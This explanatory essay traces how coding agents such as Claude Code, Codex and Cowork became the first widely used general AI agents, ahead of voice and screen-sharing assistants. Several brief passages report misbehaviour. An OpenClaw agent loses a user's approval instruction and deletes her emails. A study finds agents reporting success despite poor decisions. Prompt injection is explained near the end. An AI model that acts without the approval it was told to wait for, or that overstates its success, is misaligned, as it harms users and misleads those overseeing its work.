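# Why coding agents became the first widely used AI agents, ahead of voice and screen-sharing assistants

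## What is a coding agent, and in what sense did it come first?

A coding agent is an AI system that does tasks on a computer by writing and running code. It issues a command, reads the text output and uses it to choose the next command, often repeating this many times before reporting to the user. The two best-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both came out in the first half of 2025 as tools for programmers, but users soon tried them on other tasks. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) mentions tax preparation and maintaining personal notes.

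In 2024, many people imagined an assistant that would talk, watch the screen and click through apps for its user, and by the end of the year parts of it existed. The newsletter AI with Allie described 2024 as the year when text-only chat died, and pointed to Google's Astra and ChatGPT with Vision, which could take in a user's screen and surroundings. In *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) called the new voice and live camera modes science fiction come to life, but noted that agents still hadn't really happened. Assistants could talk and watch, but a system that could take on a job and finish it was still missing. When people did begin handing over long jobs, they gave them to coding agents, which worked by typing commands into a text window.

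### Models, chatbots and agents

All of these products use a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Willison's *How coding agents work* gives the example "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly complete with "mat". Larger models complete harder text in the same way, including the body of a computer program. Many current models are also multimodal, meaning they take in or produce images, sound or video as well as text. The same model can serve in a coding agent or a multimodal assistant, and the two products differ in how the whole system acts.

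On its own, a model only produces output. It doesn't retain the previous exchange, so the surrounding software has to send the entire conversation again with each new message. In a chatbot, that software does little more than show the reply and wait. If a user asks how to rename three hundred files, the reply may well contain the right command, but the user has to copy it, run it and paste any error message back into the chat. Sebastian Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* locates the step from chat to agent at the point where the software itself runs the command and returns the result to the model.

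Engineers call this software the harness. It gives the model a list of tools, which are functions such as "read this file" or "run this command". A tool call is model output, in an agreed format, that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The harness finds the call in the text and executes it, usually after checks such as whether the tool exists, whether the file is inside the folder the user opened, and whether the action needs the user's approval. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, nothing on the disk changes until the harness runs the tool. Product names tend to obscure the distinction between harness and model. Claude Code, for example, is a harness, and Claude Fable 5 is one of the models it can run.

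An agent is a model in a harness, pursuing a goal over many steps. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) write the combination as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which actions take effect and U the person or institution that delegates the task. The notation adds little mathematically, but it helps prevent the common error of attributing a system's abilities to the model alone. Even a strong model can't act without tools, while a weak one can do a great deal if it has somebody's passwords. Test scores attributed to a model often reflect the model and harness together.

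What an agent can reach depends on its interface. Most people use computers through a graphical interface, where they click on windows, buttons and menus. On a command line, the user types a command to run a program, and the program returns text. Programs can also call one another directly, without a screen, through an API (application programming interface), by sending a request that names an operation and supplies its inputs.

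Playing a song shows the difference. A person opens the music app, types into the search box and clicks on the right result. When Willison asked Claude Code in February 2026 to play an Olivia Rodrigo song on his Mac, the model produced a few lines of AppleScript, a language for controlling Mac applications. The script searched his library for the title and played the first match. (He had sent the request through a day-old remote-control feature that kept returning server errors, so it's not clear that he got to hear the song.)

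Many agents have tools without being coding agents. Ivanov and colleagues describe a simple banking agent with four tools, for reading a balance, withdrawing money, depositing money and transferring funds. It can't handle requests that need anything else. A coding agent can add to its abilities by writing small programs as it works and installing other people's software when it lacks something.

### One turn of the agent loop

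Michael Bolin, who helps build Codex at OpenAI, describes its central cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, and control then goes back to the user.

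Nothing in that cycle is specific to programming. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who don't program. The launch post, *Cowork* (2026), suggests using it to sort and rename a folder of downloads, or to build an expenses spreadsheet from screenshots. Suppose someone has a folder of sixty receipts and types a request to sort them by month and total the spending.

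The harness first assembles the prompt from standing instructions, the list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request. The model's first output is a tool call to list the files. The harness runs the command and gets back the names of sixty files, including PDFs and photographs with names like IMG_4127. It appends the list to the prompt and sends everything to the model again.

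The model next writes a short script to pull the date and the total out of each PDF. The script fails with an error message about missing software for reading PDFs. The harness adds that message to the prompt, as it did with the file list, and the model then outputs a command to install the software. The script now runs and returns figures for forty-one files. The other nineteen are photographs, which a multimodal model can read once the harness passes the images in. One receipt is dated 03/04, which could mean March or April, so the model might next check other receipts from the same shop, or stop and ask the user.

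A last script creates a folder for each month, moves the files and writes the spreadsheet. Another command counts the files to confirm that none went missing. The model then ends the turn by returning a plain message, such as "I sorted 60 receipts into 7 folders", instead of a tool call. The user wanted the folders and the spreadsheet, and the message only marks the end of the work.

With a chatbot, the user has to make the correction in the middle. An agent's ability to make it also has a limit that matters outside programming. Missing software produces an error message, but misreading a total of 78.00 as 18.00 does not. When Ivanov and colleagues set agents to work in business software, faulty code led to visible errors, but a poor business decision often went through silently, and the agent almost always reported success.

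Bolin calls the whole sequence one turn, even if it contains hundreds of tool calls. Every query repeats what came before, so the prompt keeps growing, but each model has a maximum length it can handle, called its context window. Once the history passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction. Compaction can lose information. Willison quotes a user named Summer Yue, who told OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on personal computers, to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. Her large inbox triggered compaction, the instruction was lost, and the agent began deleting emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

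### Voice, screen-sharing and computer use

"Multimodal assistant" covers three kinds of product that people often lump together, though they do quite different amounts of work for the user.

A voice assistant listens and replies in speech. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa are older examples, and ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode is a newer one that uses a language model. A screen-sharing assistant receives live video from the user's screen or phone camera and talks about it. It might explain which setting to change in a spreadsheet program, but the user still makes the change. Both kinds of assistant can be useful and popular without anyone delegating a task to them.

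A computer-use agent takes over the mouse. It works in the same loop as a coding agent, except that the harness feeds the model screenshots instead of text, and the model outputs clicks and keystrokes. In principle it can use anything a person can operate, but the early products could get stuck on small things. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Cal Newport describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes on a property website trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu.

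Of these products, the computer-use agent is the coding agent's direct competitor, since both carry out tasks. Voice and screen-sharing assistants compete instead to be the default way to talk to a computer. Some products combine these categories. For example, Anthropic lets users pair Cowork, which is built like a coding agent, with a Chrome extension so that it can use websites when a task requires it.

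### What "first" means

The claim is that coding agents were the first general-purpose AI agents to be widely used, and that at first their users were mainly programmers.

Chatbots reached far more people than coding agents did, and sooner. Siri and Alexa were in phones and homes a decade before Claude Code existed. But users couldn't give any of them hours of open-ended work. Chatbots mainly answered questions, and Siri and Alexa carried out short commands such as setting a timer.

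The line between chatbots and agents is blurry. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) is a study of Codex by OpenAI staff and two academics whom the company paid as contractors. It treats ChatGPT as conversational and Codex as agentic, but concedes that the distinction isn't absolute. Some people chat with Codex, and ChatGPT can browse the web and run code. In one week of June 2026, 60.3 percent of Codex turns used at least one external tool, as did 21.9 percent of ChatGPT turns.

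"General reach" means that the agent can attempt whatever the computer's files, programs and network connections allow, not just a set of actions that a developer chose in advance. This excludes the banking agent with its four tools and many business products of the period that were called "agents". According to the newsletter article *Agents on the Desktop*, most practical systems other than coding agents relied less on the model to decide what to do next.

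Deep Research, which OpenAI launched a couple of months before Codex, is harder to classify. In this mode, ChatGPT spends many minutes reading the web and then writes a report. It works over many steps towards a goal, so it is an agent by any sensible definition. But it lacks general reach because it doesn't reorganize users' files or operate their programs. If the claim didn't require general reach, Deep Research might deserve at least a share of first place.

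Ajeya Cotra, who funded AI safety research at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote around January 2025 that agents seemed far more useful to programmers and machine-learning engineers than to everyone else. She was getting almost no use out of them herself. Neither Claude Code nor Codex was out yet. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, dates the rapid growth in adoption of coding agents from March 2025.

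"Wide adoption" is open to dispute, because it can mean that many people use a product or that they hand over a lot of work to it. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1 percent of individual account holders active on ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous four weeks, yet Codex produced 16.5 percent of the output that individuals generated across the two products. The first figure is a fair reason to say that Codex is not widely adopted. But OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users, with developers still the largest group.

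People disagree more sharply about the word "general". Willison considers Claude Code and Codex general agents "disguised as a tool for programmers", and Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents* goes further, saying they meet some definitions of artificial general intelligence. Newport, writing in January 2026, saw no equivalent of Claude Code for other kinds of work. Ivanov and colleagues take a middle position, having watched an agent handle simple business tasks reliably but fail at complicated ones. Usage records and trials on work outside software bear on both disputes but need not settle them the same way, because an agent could prove general and still have few users outside programming.

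## What kinds of assistant did people predict?

People predicted a general AI assistant well before ChatGPT. They mostly agreed on the errands it would run, such as shopping and booking travel, but differed on whether it would click through screens or call APIs. Those who mentioned programming in the early predictions usually treated it as one errand among many.

### Screens or APIs

In December 2016, OpenAI released Universe, a platform for training agents on games, websites and other software. The agents took the pixels on the screen as input and acted through a virtual keyboard and mouse, so they could use a program without help from its developers. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) applied the same approach to web tasks such as filling in a form or booking a flight.

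Also in December 2016, the writer Daniel Miessler published a short book called *The Real Internet of Things*, in which the assistant barely needs a screen. Every object and business would have an API, which he called a daemon, and assistants would interact with these APIs. In one scene, a woman asks her assistant for headphones. The assistant fetches a product list from the company's daemon, and she chooses and orders without using the company's own systems.

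Magnus, Miessler's own AI assistant, later graded his predictions in *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI* (2026), and disclosed its bias. Magnus gave a grade of "mostly right" to the claim that businesses would design their services for assistants instead of people. Many businesses now publish interfaces for agents, but they still design for humans first. Magnus left open the larger claim, that people would mainly reach technology through an assistant, because most people still use apps directly.

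Kokotajlo (2021) wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a story about the next five years, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In its 2022, people dream of assistants that can navigate the internet for them. A user would type "Buy me a USB stick", and the assistant would compare prices and reviews and make the purchase. It could also build the user a personal website from their files. By 2023 everyone is saying that assistants are just around the corner, although most of the apps don't work yet. The hype starts to fade in 2024, and the assistants become useful for serious work in 2026.

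The models in this story are multimodal, but they become agents only after companies train them to play games. They use reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward for success, until the models can play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts. The companies then use the same method to build assistants that can do paid work.

Kokotajlo reviewed the essay with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He felt good about his predictions of assistants and their timing, and called 2026 the year of the AI assistant. He said he had been totally wrong about Diplomacy. Companies had instead built training environments from coding, maths and web research problems. He had also imagined assistants playing video games with their users, without considering how expensive it would be to process the images or how little extra revenue it would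 bring.

His high mark for the date seems fair. But he didn't say whether the assistant of 2026 would work by clicking, calling APIs or writing code, so his prediction about the assistant could have been right in any of the three cases. He was wrong about the training, and a correct prediction there might have helped readers tell which of the three to expect.

In September 2022 the startup Adept showed ACT-1, a model that worked inside a web browser. In the demonstration videos a user typed a request, such as finding a house within a budget, and the model clicked, typed and scrolled on a property website. Adept expected people to eventually do most of their computing in natural language instead of through graphical interfaces.

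In November 2023, Bill Gates predicted that within five years people would stop choosing a different app for each task and would just tell their device what they wanted. He called this the biggest revolution in computing since people went from typing commands to tapping icons, but the first agents to catch on had people typing commands again. Gates also expected agents to write code, so that anyone could get a new app by describing it. His five years run until late 2028, so it's too early to call the forecast wrong.

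### What companies announced in 2024

By 2024 large companies were announcing assistants on stage. In May OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation and respond to live video. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the new voice and video mode the best computer interface he had ever used. He looked forward to later adding the ability to act on the user's behalf. The next day Google showed Project Astra, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, presented as a step towards a universal agent for everyday life. In the demonstration a woman walks around an office pointing a phone camera at things, and Astra tells her where she left her glasses.

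In June, Apple announced a more active assistant, a version of Siri that would understand what was on the user's screen and carry out tasks across several apps. Siri would call specific actions that developers made available in their apps, rather than clicking through the apps itself. This is closer to Miessler's daemons than to Universe.

These announcements committed the companies to products but gave little indication of how much work people would hand over to them. Apple's also misled some outside forecasters. The annual State of AI Report, which publishes predictions each year and grades them the next, predicted in 2024 that Apple's research would speed up personal AI running on people's own devices. It later graded that prediction as wrong.

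In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a "drop-in remote worker" by around 2027. A company would take it on like a new hire. It would message colleagues, use the same software as everyone else and work independently for weeks to complete a project. He listed computer use among the abilities that models still lacked. The "drop-in" part mattered because he thought companies would get limited use out of weaker models, which took too much effort to fit into a business.

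Aschenbrenner's worker would also submit code changes, as a human engineer does. Coding agents therefore seem more like an early part of his forecast than a contradiction of it, usable by people who could integrate them into their work themselves.

Altman made the best-known prediction in January 2025, when he wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change the output of companies. The prediction is hard to grade because he wrote "may" and didn't specify how many agents would count, what interface they would use, or what profession they would work in. Newport, whose article takes its title from this prediction, judged that it had failed, but a software company whose engineers spent the autumn of 2025 delegating to Claude Code could reasonably say that it had come true for them.

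### A forecast that coding agents would lead

Three months after Altman's statement, Kokotajlo and four colleagues published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI progress that begins in mid-2025 with the chapter "Stumbling Agents". In the scenario, companies advertise computer-use agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up the month's expenses in a budget spreadsheet, but these agents "struggle to get widespread usage". Meanwhile, coding and research agents begin to transform their professions without much public attention. The coding agents take instructions through workplace chat and make substantial changes to code on their own, sometimes saving hours or even days.

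In the scenario, coding leads partly because the fictional AI company wants to speed up its own research, so it prioritises the skills that research needs. The company also has a lot of its own code to train on, and it is easy to give a model automatic feedback on code. Kokotajlo stressed the role of company priorities when he spoke to the columnist Ross Douthat. He said AI companies were focusing hard on automating coding before other jobs, so coding might be among the first jobs to go, though call centre work could conceivably go sooner.

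The group graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It judged the passage on personal assistants correct, citing ChatGPT Agent, whose launch page opened with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia. The post gives no usage figures for computer-use agents and says only that they did indeed struggle. For coding agents, it reports that by early September 2025 Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. The group thought coding agents had possibly been slightly more reliable than it expected, but conceded that not much of the work had come in through Slack or Teams.

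The forecast was less impressive than it might look, because it was partly a description of early 2025, extended by a few months. OpenAI had released Operator, a computer-use agent, in January 2025, and the coding agent Devin was already on sale for $500 a month. The LessWrong post *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) points out that some of the predictions people counted as successes were already true of Devin and Operator when the scenario came out. Cotra had also noticed in January that agents were much more useful to programmers than to her.

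*AI 2027* still correctly put coding agents ahead of personal assistants, even though advertising at the time focused on the latter. Another LessWrong post, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), argues that the scenario may have underestimated how much software work agents would already be doing by that autumn.

### Forecasts of test scores

In the scenario's footnotes, the AI Futures Project predicted that by mid-2025 the best agents would score 65 percent on OSWorld, a benchmark of short everyday tasks in real desktop applications, and 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests to check each fix. It put a skilled but non-expert human at about 70 percent on OSWorld. It expected computer-use agents to do nearly as well as people on that test but still have few users.

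A few months earlier, a larger group of forecasters had answered similar questions in a survey by the website AI Digest, which was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Respondents predicted the best score on each benchmark by the end of 2025. Every question was optional, and roughly 350 to 380 people answered the ones on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified. The forecasting site Metaculus put the same questions to its users in its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, but only about ten people answered each. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the survey's forecasts with the results.

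| | OSWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Best score given to survey respondents | 24.5% | 55% |
| *AI 2027* forecast for mid-2025 | 65% | 85% |
| Best score in mid-July 2025 | 45.2% | about 75% |
| Survey median for the end of 2025 | 60% | 88% |
| Metaculus forecast for the end of 2025 | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Result at the end of 2025 | 72.6% | 80.9% |

The survey's median forecast was about 13 points too low on the screen benchmark and 7 points too high on the coding one. Yet in 2025, coding agents pleasantly surprised users, while computer-use agents disappointed them. The disappointment was more about how little people used computer-use agents than about their test scores in December.

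The survey alone can't establish that, because it had no question about how many people would use an agent, but it did have one about revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. That figure includes revenue from both chatbots and agents, so it doesn't directly measure either, but it makes it hard to argue that people were generally slow to pay for AI that year.

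The December scores don't show that computer-use agents were weaker than these forecasters had expected while people were first trying them out. In mid-July 2025, when Claude Code was in the middle of its tenfold growth, the best OSWorld score was 20 points behind the forecast in *AI 2027*, and the best SWE-bench Verified score was 10 points behind. One of the scenario's co-authors replied to *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* that "mid-2025" had been supposed to mean the end of August, but agreed with most of the criticism. Most of the catching up happened later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62 percent on OSWorld at the end of September, and a system built on GPT-5 reached 70 percent a few days after that.

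Those later scores come from a revised test, OSWorld-Verified, which replaced the original in the summer. Readers of *Checking in on AI-2027* argued about whether the two were comparable. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rose from 28 percent on the old version to 36 on the new one, which suggests an easier test, but Operator fell from 38 to 31. Epoch AI notes that a tenth of the tasks rely on live web data, which can change between runs. It first recorded the end-of-year result as 66.3 percent and later raised it to 72.6. The survey's median was 13 points below the higher figure and 6 points below the lower one.

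Forecasters who predicted low scores on OSWorld tended to think that it needed multimodal skills, which models were bad at. Those who predicted high scores saw it as an engineering problem that more researcher time would solve. Epoch AI considers the multimodal argument overstated, because an agent can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface. If so, the pessimists may have been right that models were weak at multimodal skills but wrong about how much OSWorld required them. A score of 72.6 percent would then be weaker evidence of progress at reading screens and clicking than it seems, and the contrast with coding would shrink.

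The optimists correctly argued that SWE-bench Verified's tasks suited the new reasoning models and that AI companies were working hard to score well on it. It's still not obvious why the best score stopped near 81 percent. Faulty questions don't seem to be the cause, since they make up an estimated 5 to 10 percent of the test, and the models that Epoch AI has run have together solved 87 percent of the problems. Good forecasters also expected too much progress. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, its staff member Jonas Vollmer came tenth out of 413 in the survey, but he was too optimistic on this question, and it was his worst relative to the others.

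During the survey, OpenAI also announced its o3 model with a reported score of 71.7 percent, far above the 55 percent that respondents had first seen. Binksmith and colleagues didn't count the new score because it was the best of five attempts, and a working programmer has no answer key for picking out the best one. Some respondents reasoned from the lower number and some from the higher, so an error of 7 points on this question isn't very meaningful.

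### How representative are these predictions?

It's easy to pick predictions that make past forecasters look foolish. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collected dozens of AI predictions from public statements and graded those that had come due. Most of those had overestimated AI. Taylor attributes this partly to a selection effect, since people who make notable predictions about the next year or two are likely to expect AI to be impressive.

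Demonstrations have a similar problem, because people remember the ones that made good videos, such as ACT-1 and Astra. An agent that edits files in a text window is dull to watch, so a forecast built around one would have been easy to overlook or forget. The examples from 2016 to 2024 in this section are mostly famous, so they can't show what share of people in the field expected a screen-based assistant.

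The AI Digest survey is better in this respect because AI Digest asked everyone the same questions and kept all the answers. But its respondents, who included Cotra in third place, were an unusual group. AI Digest found them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

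Taylor's collection also contains many overly optimistic predictions about coding. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, which Taylor grades as false in any sense that matters. Mark Zuckerberg guessed that AI would write most of the code for some of Meta's projects within 12 to 18 months. An enthusiast on X predicted that Manus, a general-purpose agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement, but this was also false.

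Some people expected both coding agents and agents that could operate a computer as a person does. Anthropic had already released Claude Code when it predicted that powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027 and be able to navigate every interface available to a human doing digital work. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, later said he had expected computer use to be better by then. By early 2025, many of the industry's boldest forecasts were about code, which doesn't fit well with the idea that everyone was waiting for an assistant that talks and clicks. The product launches of 2024 fit that idea much better.

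## How did coding tools become agents that operate a computer?

While companies were demonstrating assistants that would book flights, programmers were already using simpler AI tools at work. Over about four years, successive tools each took over a step that programmers had been doing by hand. By 2025, the newest tools could do much of what a person does at a keyboard, including work other than writing software.

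### The history before 2025

GitHub Copilot, which GitHub previewed in June 2021, was an autocomplete tool. As a programmer typed, it showed a possible continuation in grey, sometimes a whole function, which the programmer could accept by pressing a key. It used an OpenAI model named Codex, a name OpenAI reused for its agent four years later. Copilot didn't run the code it suggested, so the programmer had to find out whether it worked.

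ChatGPT, released in November 2022, let people describe in ordinary language a program they had no idea how to start, or paste in an error message and ask what it meant. Users still did the harness's job by hand, running the code themselves and pasting the results back into the chat.

OpenAI automated part of that in 2023 with Code Interpreter, which let ChatGPT write a Python program, run it on OpenAI's servers and try again after an error. Someone could upload a spreadsheet and get back a chart. Willison (2025), in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP*, calls it the first big example of giving a model files and a place to run commands. It was already an agent loop, two years before Claude Code, and its users didn't have to be programmers. But it ran in a sealed container with no internet connection and only the files the user had uploaded, so it couldn't access anything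 on the user's own computer.

In 2024 agents began running the loop in repositories, the folders that hold a software project's code and change history. The startup Cognition showed Devin in March, and researchers at Princeton released SWE-agent that spring, along with experiments on which commands suit a model best. Both agents could take an issue, such as a bug report, then search the code, edit files and run tests without a person choosing each step. Devin's users assigned it a task and later received a pull request, a proposed change for a person to review. They could do other work in the meantime, which no autocomplete or chatbot had allowed. The results were mixed, according to the introduction to Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a podcast interview from spring 2025.

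### How Claude Code began

Boris Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024 and started building small programs to learn how the company's API worked. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he recalls making "the cheapest possible thing", a program that ran in the terminal, where people type commands, so he didn't have to build an interface. He asked it what music he was listening to, and the model wrote AppleScript to query his music player. Cherny didn't know AppleScript and said it wouldn't have occurred to him to answer that question by writing code.

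Cherny's other early uses also had little to do with software engineering. He told Latent Space that he had the program comment on his music, take screenshots of his video player and explain what was happening in them. So the ancestor of Claude Code was briefly a small multimodal assistant, fairly similar to the ones OpenAI and Google had demonstrated that May. He found it fun, but it "felt very useful" only after he gave it access to the terminal and the ability to code, and he then began using it every day. *How Claude Code is built* (Orosz, 2025) traces the idea to a conversation with Cat Wu, who was researching how AI agents use computers. After that conversation, Cherny decided to let the model do more than run AppleScript.

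Cherny tried a screen-watching assistant and a coding agent within a few months of each other and kept using the coding agent, but his choice is limited evidence of what other people would prefer. He was an engineer, so an agent that could code was always likely to be more useful to him than one that could explain a video. An accountant with the same prototype might not have reached the same conclusion.

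The prototype spread first to the people sitting near Cherny, then to the rest of Anthropic's engineers and researchers. According to Platformer, a fifth of the engineers started using the first internal version the day it came out. Wu used it to build charts from data and sent Cherny so much feedback that he asked for her to be its product manager.

Cherny told Latent Space that there had been "no master plan". A year later he told Platformer that Anthropic had long known that any product it built should involve coding, since this would help it train better coding models and study safety. Both can be true if the focus on coding was more planned than the choice of a terminal. He said that nobody had expected the coding product to run in one.

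He also described a "product overhang", meaning that models could already do things that no product let them do. He remembers the coding products of 2024 as all being editors or additions to editors, offering fancy autocomplete at best. That account leaves out some competing tools. Devin was already on sale by the end of that year, and the open-source tool Aider had been editing code from the command line since 2023.

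Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview on 24 February 2025 and made it generally available on 22 May. OpenAI released a command-line version of Codex on 16 April, and a month later a cloud version, which worked on a copy of the user's repository.

### Why such an old interface suited it

Programmers kept typing commands after most people switched to windows and icons. A program that runs in a terminal can use the user's files and installed software from the start. Cherny gave this access as the main difference between Claude Code and Claude on the web, which couldn't run commands on the user's machine or see what was in a folder. Code Interpreter could run code and use the results to decide what to do next, but it didn't have access to the user's machine. Claude Code could do both, and it didn't need a special connection to each program it used.

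The command line also makes it easy to combine programs. Unix, the family of operating systems behind macOS and Linux, has a long tradition of small tools that each do one job and pass text to the next. Cherny described Claude Code as another Unix utility. If an automatic checker finds a thousand style violations in some code, a user can start a thousand copies of Claude Code without anyone designing a screen for the task or clicking through it each time. Each copy fixes one violation and submits the change.

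Command-line programs usually come with instructions too. Typing a program's name followed by "--help" brings up a list of what it can do. Willison points out that models can use this option to look up a tool when they need it, so the harness doesn't have to describe it in advance. He contrasts this with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside services. GitHub's official MCP connection uses tens of thousands of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, before any work begins. A few more connections leave little room in the context window.

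Finally, there was very little product to build. Cherny said that a company wanting broad appeal immediately would have made an editor like Cursor, which he admired and many programmers already used. His team wanted something that would improve as the models did, so they added as little as possible. They tried several clever ways to compact long conversations and settled on asking Claude for a summary. For memory, they used a text file that the harness reads at the start.

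This directness made Claude Code expensive. Users paid for the tokens it used, which came to about $6 a day for the average user in spring 2025, when a Cursor subscription cost $20 a month. The bigger drawback was that most people find a terminal intimidating. According to Cherny, even a lot of engineers don't want to touch one.

### Taxes, notes and a poor name

Anthropic's own staff were soon using Claude Code for research, making videos and taking notes. On 29 September 2025, the company renamed the Claude Code SDK the Claude Agent SDK. The SDK (software development kit) lets other developers build on the harness inside Claude Code. Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* (2025) explains that the company had given Claude a terminal so it could write code as programmers do, which also made it effective at other digital work. By then the same harness powered almost all of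 Anthropic's major agents.

The post gives the example of an email agent that has a few dedicated tools, such as one for searching messages, and can write code for everything else. If the answer to a question is in a PDF attachment, the agent can download the file, convert it to text and search it. If the user wants a rule for incoming mail, the agent can write a small program to apply it.

The harness transferred to office work more easily than the feedback did, because a programmer's agent can check its work by running tests, while email has no tests to run. Anthropic suggests writing some rules instead, such as an error if an address isn't valid and a warning if the user has never written to that person before. For anything visual, the agent can take a screenshot and look at it. A second model can judge the tone of a draft, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is "generally not a very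 robust method".

On 16 October Anthropic introduced Skills. A skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions for the model, sometimes with scripts for it to run. The harness first gives the model only a short description of each skill, which takes a few dozen tokens, and loads the rest if a task needs it. Willison tried a skill for making animated images for the chat program Slack, which limits them to 2 megabytes. It included a function to check the file size so that the model could try again if the image was too big. He reported that the image was terrible, but he thought the skill would be easy to improve.

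Skills let people extend an agent by writing instructions in English. They need a model that can use files and run commands, so they only work inside something like a coding agent. Barry Zhang of Anthropic, whom Willison quotes, said Skills came out of a prototype he built to show that Claude Code was a general-purpose agent. Other companies' agents could also read Skills folders. In December, Anthropic published the format as an open standard, which Willison (2025) called "deliciously tiny" in *Agent Skills*.

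In his post on Skills, Willison called Claude Code "poorly named" because he thought it could automate anything a person could do by typing commands. He had predicted in January that agents would disappoint again in 2025, but in the post he wrote that he had been entirely wrong.

A journalist with no coding experience tested this over the following holidays and described the results in Transformer's *Claude Code is about so much more than coding*. Claude Code went through bank statements and invoices and drafted a tax filing, which the journalist said was entirely correct. It wrote a script to copy film records from Letterboxd into a notes app. It also checked a calendar, looked up availability on a theatre's website and booked tickets. The article credits part of this to Anthropic's Chrome extension, so the results don't show that the command line was enough for everything. They are also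 one enthusiast's successes, and the article doesn't count failures.

The article predicted that neither Claude Code nor Codex would reach the mainstream while people had to use a terminal, but that a better interface would be fairly simple to build. Anthropic released one within weeks.

### What Cowork changed

Anthropic noticed that its marketing and data teams were using Claude Code instead of the ordinary chat interface. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* presents Cowork as a response to this and to the same pattern outside the company. Cowork came out on 12 January 2026 for Mac users on the most expensive individual plans. Anthropic extended it to cheaper individual plans on 16 January, to teams and businesses on 23 January, and to Windows on 10 February.

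In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) concluded that Cowork was regular Claude Code in "a less intimidating default interface". Instead of opening a terminal, the user clicked on a tab in the Claude app, chose a folder and typed a request. The name no longer suggested programming. The largest technical change, which most users would never see, was that Cowork ran its commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, with access only to the folders the user had shared. Programmers who wanted that protection with Claude Code had to know how to set it up. Willison admitted that he habitually ran Claude Code with the permission checks off.

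Underneath, the agent still worked by typing commands. Willison asked it to check which of his recent blog drafts he had already published and suggest those closest to being ready. It began with "find", a Unix command that dates from the 1970s, and got back 46 files. It then searched his website 44 times and recommended three drafts. One of these was a set of instructions that he had already published elsewhere and never meant for the blog. He could spot the mistake because the drafts were his own, and he was still pleased with the answer.

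In *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026), Anthropic told Axios that people could trust Cowork because software engineers relied on the same architecture, and wouldn't if its output needed constant cleaning up. This argument is weaker for office work, because engineers have tests and code review to catch mistakes, while a person summarising a folder of contracts usually has neither.

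Cowork also brought the security problems of coding agents to people who knew less about them. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping the agent will follow them. Anthropic advised users to monitor Claude for suspicious actions that might indicate such an attack. Willison thought it unfair to ask this of people who weren't programmers, though he credited the company with being open about the danger.

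### OpenClaw and the Codex app

The next change was in how people gave agents instructions. OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, began on 25 November 2025. Users can send it instructions from a phone through a messaging app such as Telegram, and can schedule tasks for it. When Willison asked his copy to list its tools, the list included tools for reading and editing files, running commands, searching the web and controlling a browser.

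OpenClaw was much closer than Claude Code to the personal assistant people had imagined in 2024, since its owner could carry it around and ask it to do everyday chores. But the owner typed messages to it, and it did much of its work with shell commands. Andrej Karpathy, one of the researchers behind *World of Bits*, bought a small Mac to experiment with such software, although he was wary of OpenClaw itself. He saw "Claws" as a new layer on top of agents, one that handled scheduling and kept the agents running between requests. By mid-February OpenClaw had 600 contributors, and its creator, Peter Steinberger, announced that he was joining OpenAI and would hand the project to an independent foundation.

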